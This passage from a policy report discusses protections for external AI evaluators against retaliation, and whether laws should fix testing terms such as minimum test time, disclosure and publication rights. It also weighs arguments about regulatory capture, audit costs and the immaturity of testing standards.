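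### Protecting evaluators from retaliation

In October 2026, a month after the open letter about Anthropic's deal with Accenture, more than 200 researchers signed another letter on evaluators' independence and protection from retaliation. Concern about retaliation predates the embedded programmes. In March 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that companies' terms of service discouraged honest safety research, because testing a safeguard often means making harmful requests that the terms prohibit. Researchers risked losing their accounts or being sued.

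Researchers have asked AI companies for two commitments. A legal safe harbour would be a promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow the rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect those people's accounts from suspension, for example by letting universities or other independent bodies approve researchers in advance.

The proposal has had partial success. Signatories of the EU Code promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against external evaluators for their tests or publications after a model's release, if the evaluators meet conditions such as not misusing private user data. In 2024, the US Copyright Office recommended against a related exemption for AI research, partly because the obstacles came mostly from account bans and terms of service rather than the copyright law in question. Brundage and colleagues were still recommending safe harbours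 in January 2026, limited to auditors who follow established good practice.

A draft federal bill from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect licensed verification organisations from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. This would help evaluators who worry about being sued over a critical report, but it would also protect careless ones. AB 1405 bars registered auditors from punishing their own employees for whistleblowing.

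Pre-release evaluators test with the developer's permission, so they are less likely to be sued for breaking the terms of service. They have more reason to fear that the developer won't invite them back. None of these measures prevents a developer from excluding an evaluator from future tests, and it would be very hard to prove that a critical report was the reason.

### Whether to fix the terms by law

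The main argument for fixed rules is that they would strengthen evaluators' position in negotiations. An evaluator that refuses a five-day test today may lose the work to one that accepts, or the developer may release the model with no external test. If every developer had to allow 20 days, evaluators wouldn't need to bargain for that time, and no developer would fall behind its rivals by granting it.

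SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and follows it in every assessment, yet it got only four business days with Astra. The standard's emphasis on disclosure probably helped the public learn how short the test was, but because the standard is voluntary, it couldn't make OpenAI allow a longer one.

Voluntary schemes can also put the companies that take part at a disadvantage. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that an evaluator's records might have to be handed over in a lawsuit, as when a US court ordered the bank Capital One to produce a consultant's report on a data breach. A developer that invited no evaluators would have no such records to hand over. If the law required all large developers to have evaluators, they could no longer gain this advantage by staying out.

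Opponents and some supporters of regulation worry about capture, in which the companies under scrutiny shape the rules. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Large developers can afford compliance more easily than small ones. A $600,000 audit, the top of the AAL-1 range, would take 1.2% of a company's revenue at the FRONTIER Act's lower threshold of $50 million, but about 0.01% at the $5 billion threshold. The bill reduces this problem by reserving its most frequent assessments for the largest companies.

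Kalkar and colleagues describe a subtler form of capture. Many evaluators have personal ties to developers' staff and share their beliefs about AI risk, so even in an officially independent system, evaluators could still ask mostly the questions that developers consider important. Licensing might entrench this if the first licensed evaluators also wrote the criteria for later ones. But the present system offers little protection against capture either.

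Industry groups also object to the cost and intrusiveness of audits. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports a complaint about the "aggressive auditing regime" in the June draft, which would fine developers $1 million for each violation. A shortage of evaluators could add to the cost by causing delays. If ten developers each released six models a year and each model needed a 20-day test in each area of risk, every area would require 1,200 days of testing a year, or five teams each working 240 days. Finding five teams may be realistic for general software tests but harder for tests of biological weapons risks.

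The objection that testing is too immature for fixed rules is stronger. According to Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told a legislative hearing that AB 1405 was "premature" because auditors had no objective standards. Bennett warned that a register without such standards could lead to inconsistent audits and distrust. Events have supported part of this argument. A law requiring developers to use METR's time-horizon test in 2025 would have tied them to a measure that METR itself considered unreliable for very long tasks by 2026.

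But that is a reason not to write particular tests into law, and most of the disputed terms have little to do with which test an evaluator uses. A legislature can require developers to disclose who paid, allow a minimum time and let evaluators publish unfavourable findings without deciding how to measure a model's hacking skill. Even those terms might need revision, since 20 days could become too long if automation speeds up testing, or too short if models start working on single tasks for weeks. SB 813 allows for this by requiring the state to review its criteria regularly.
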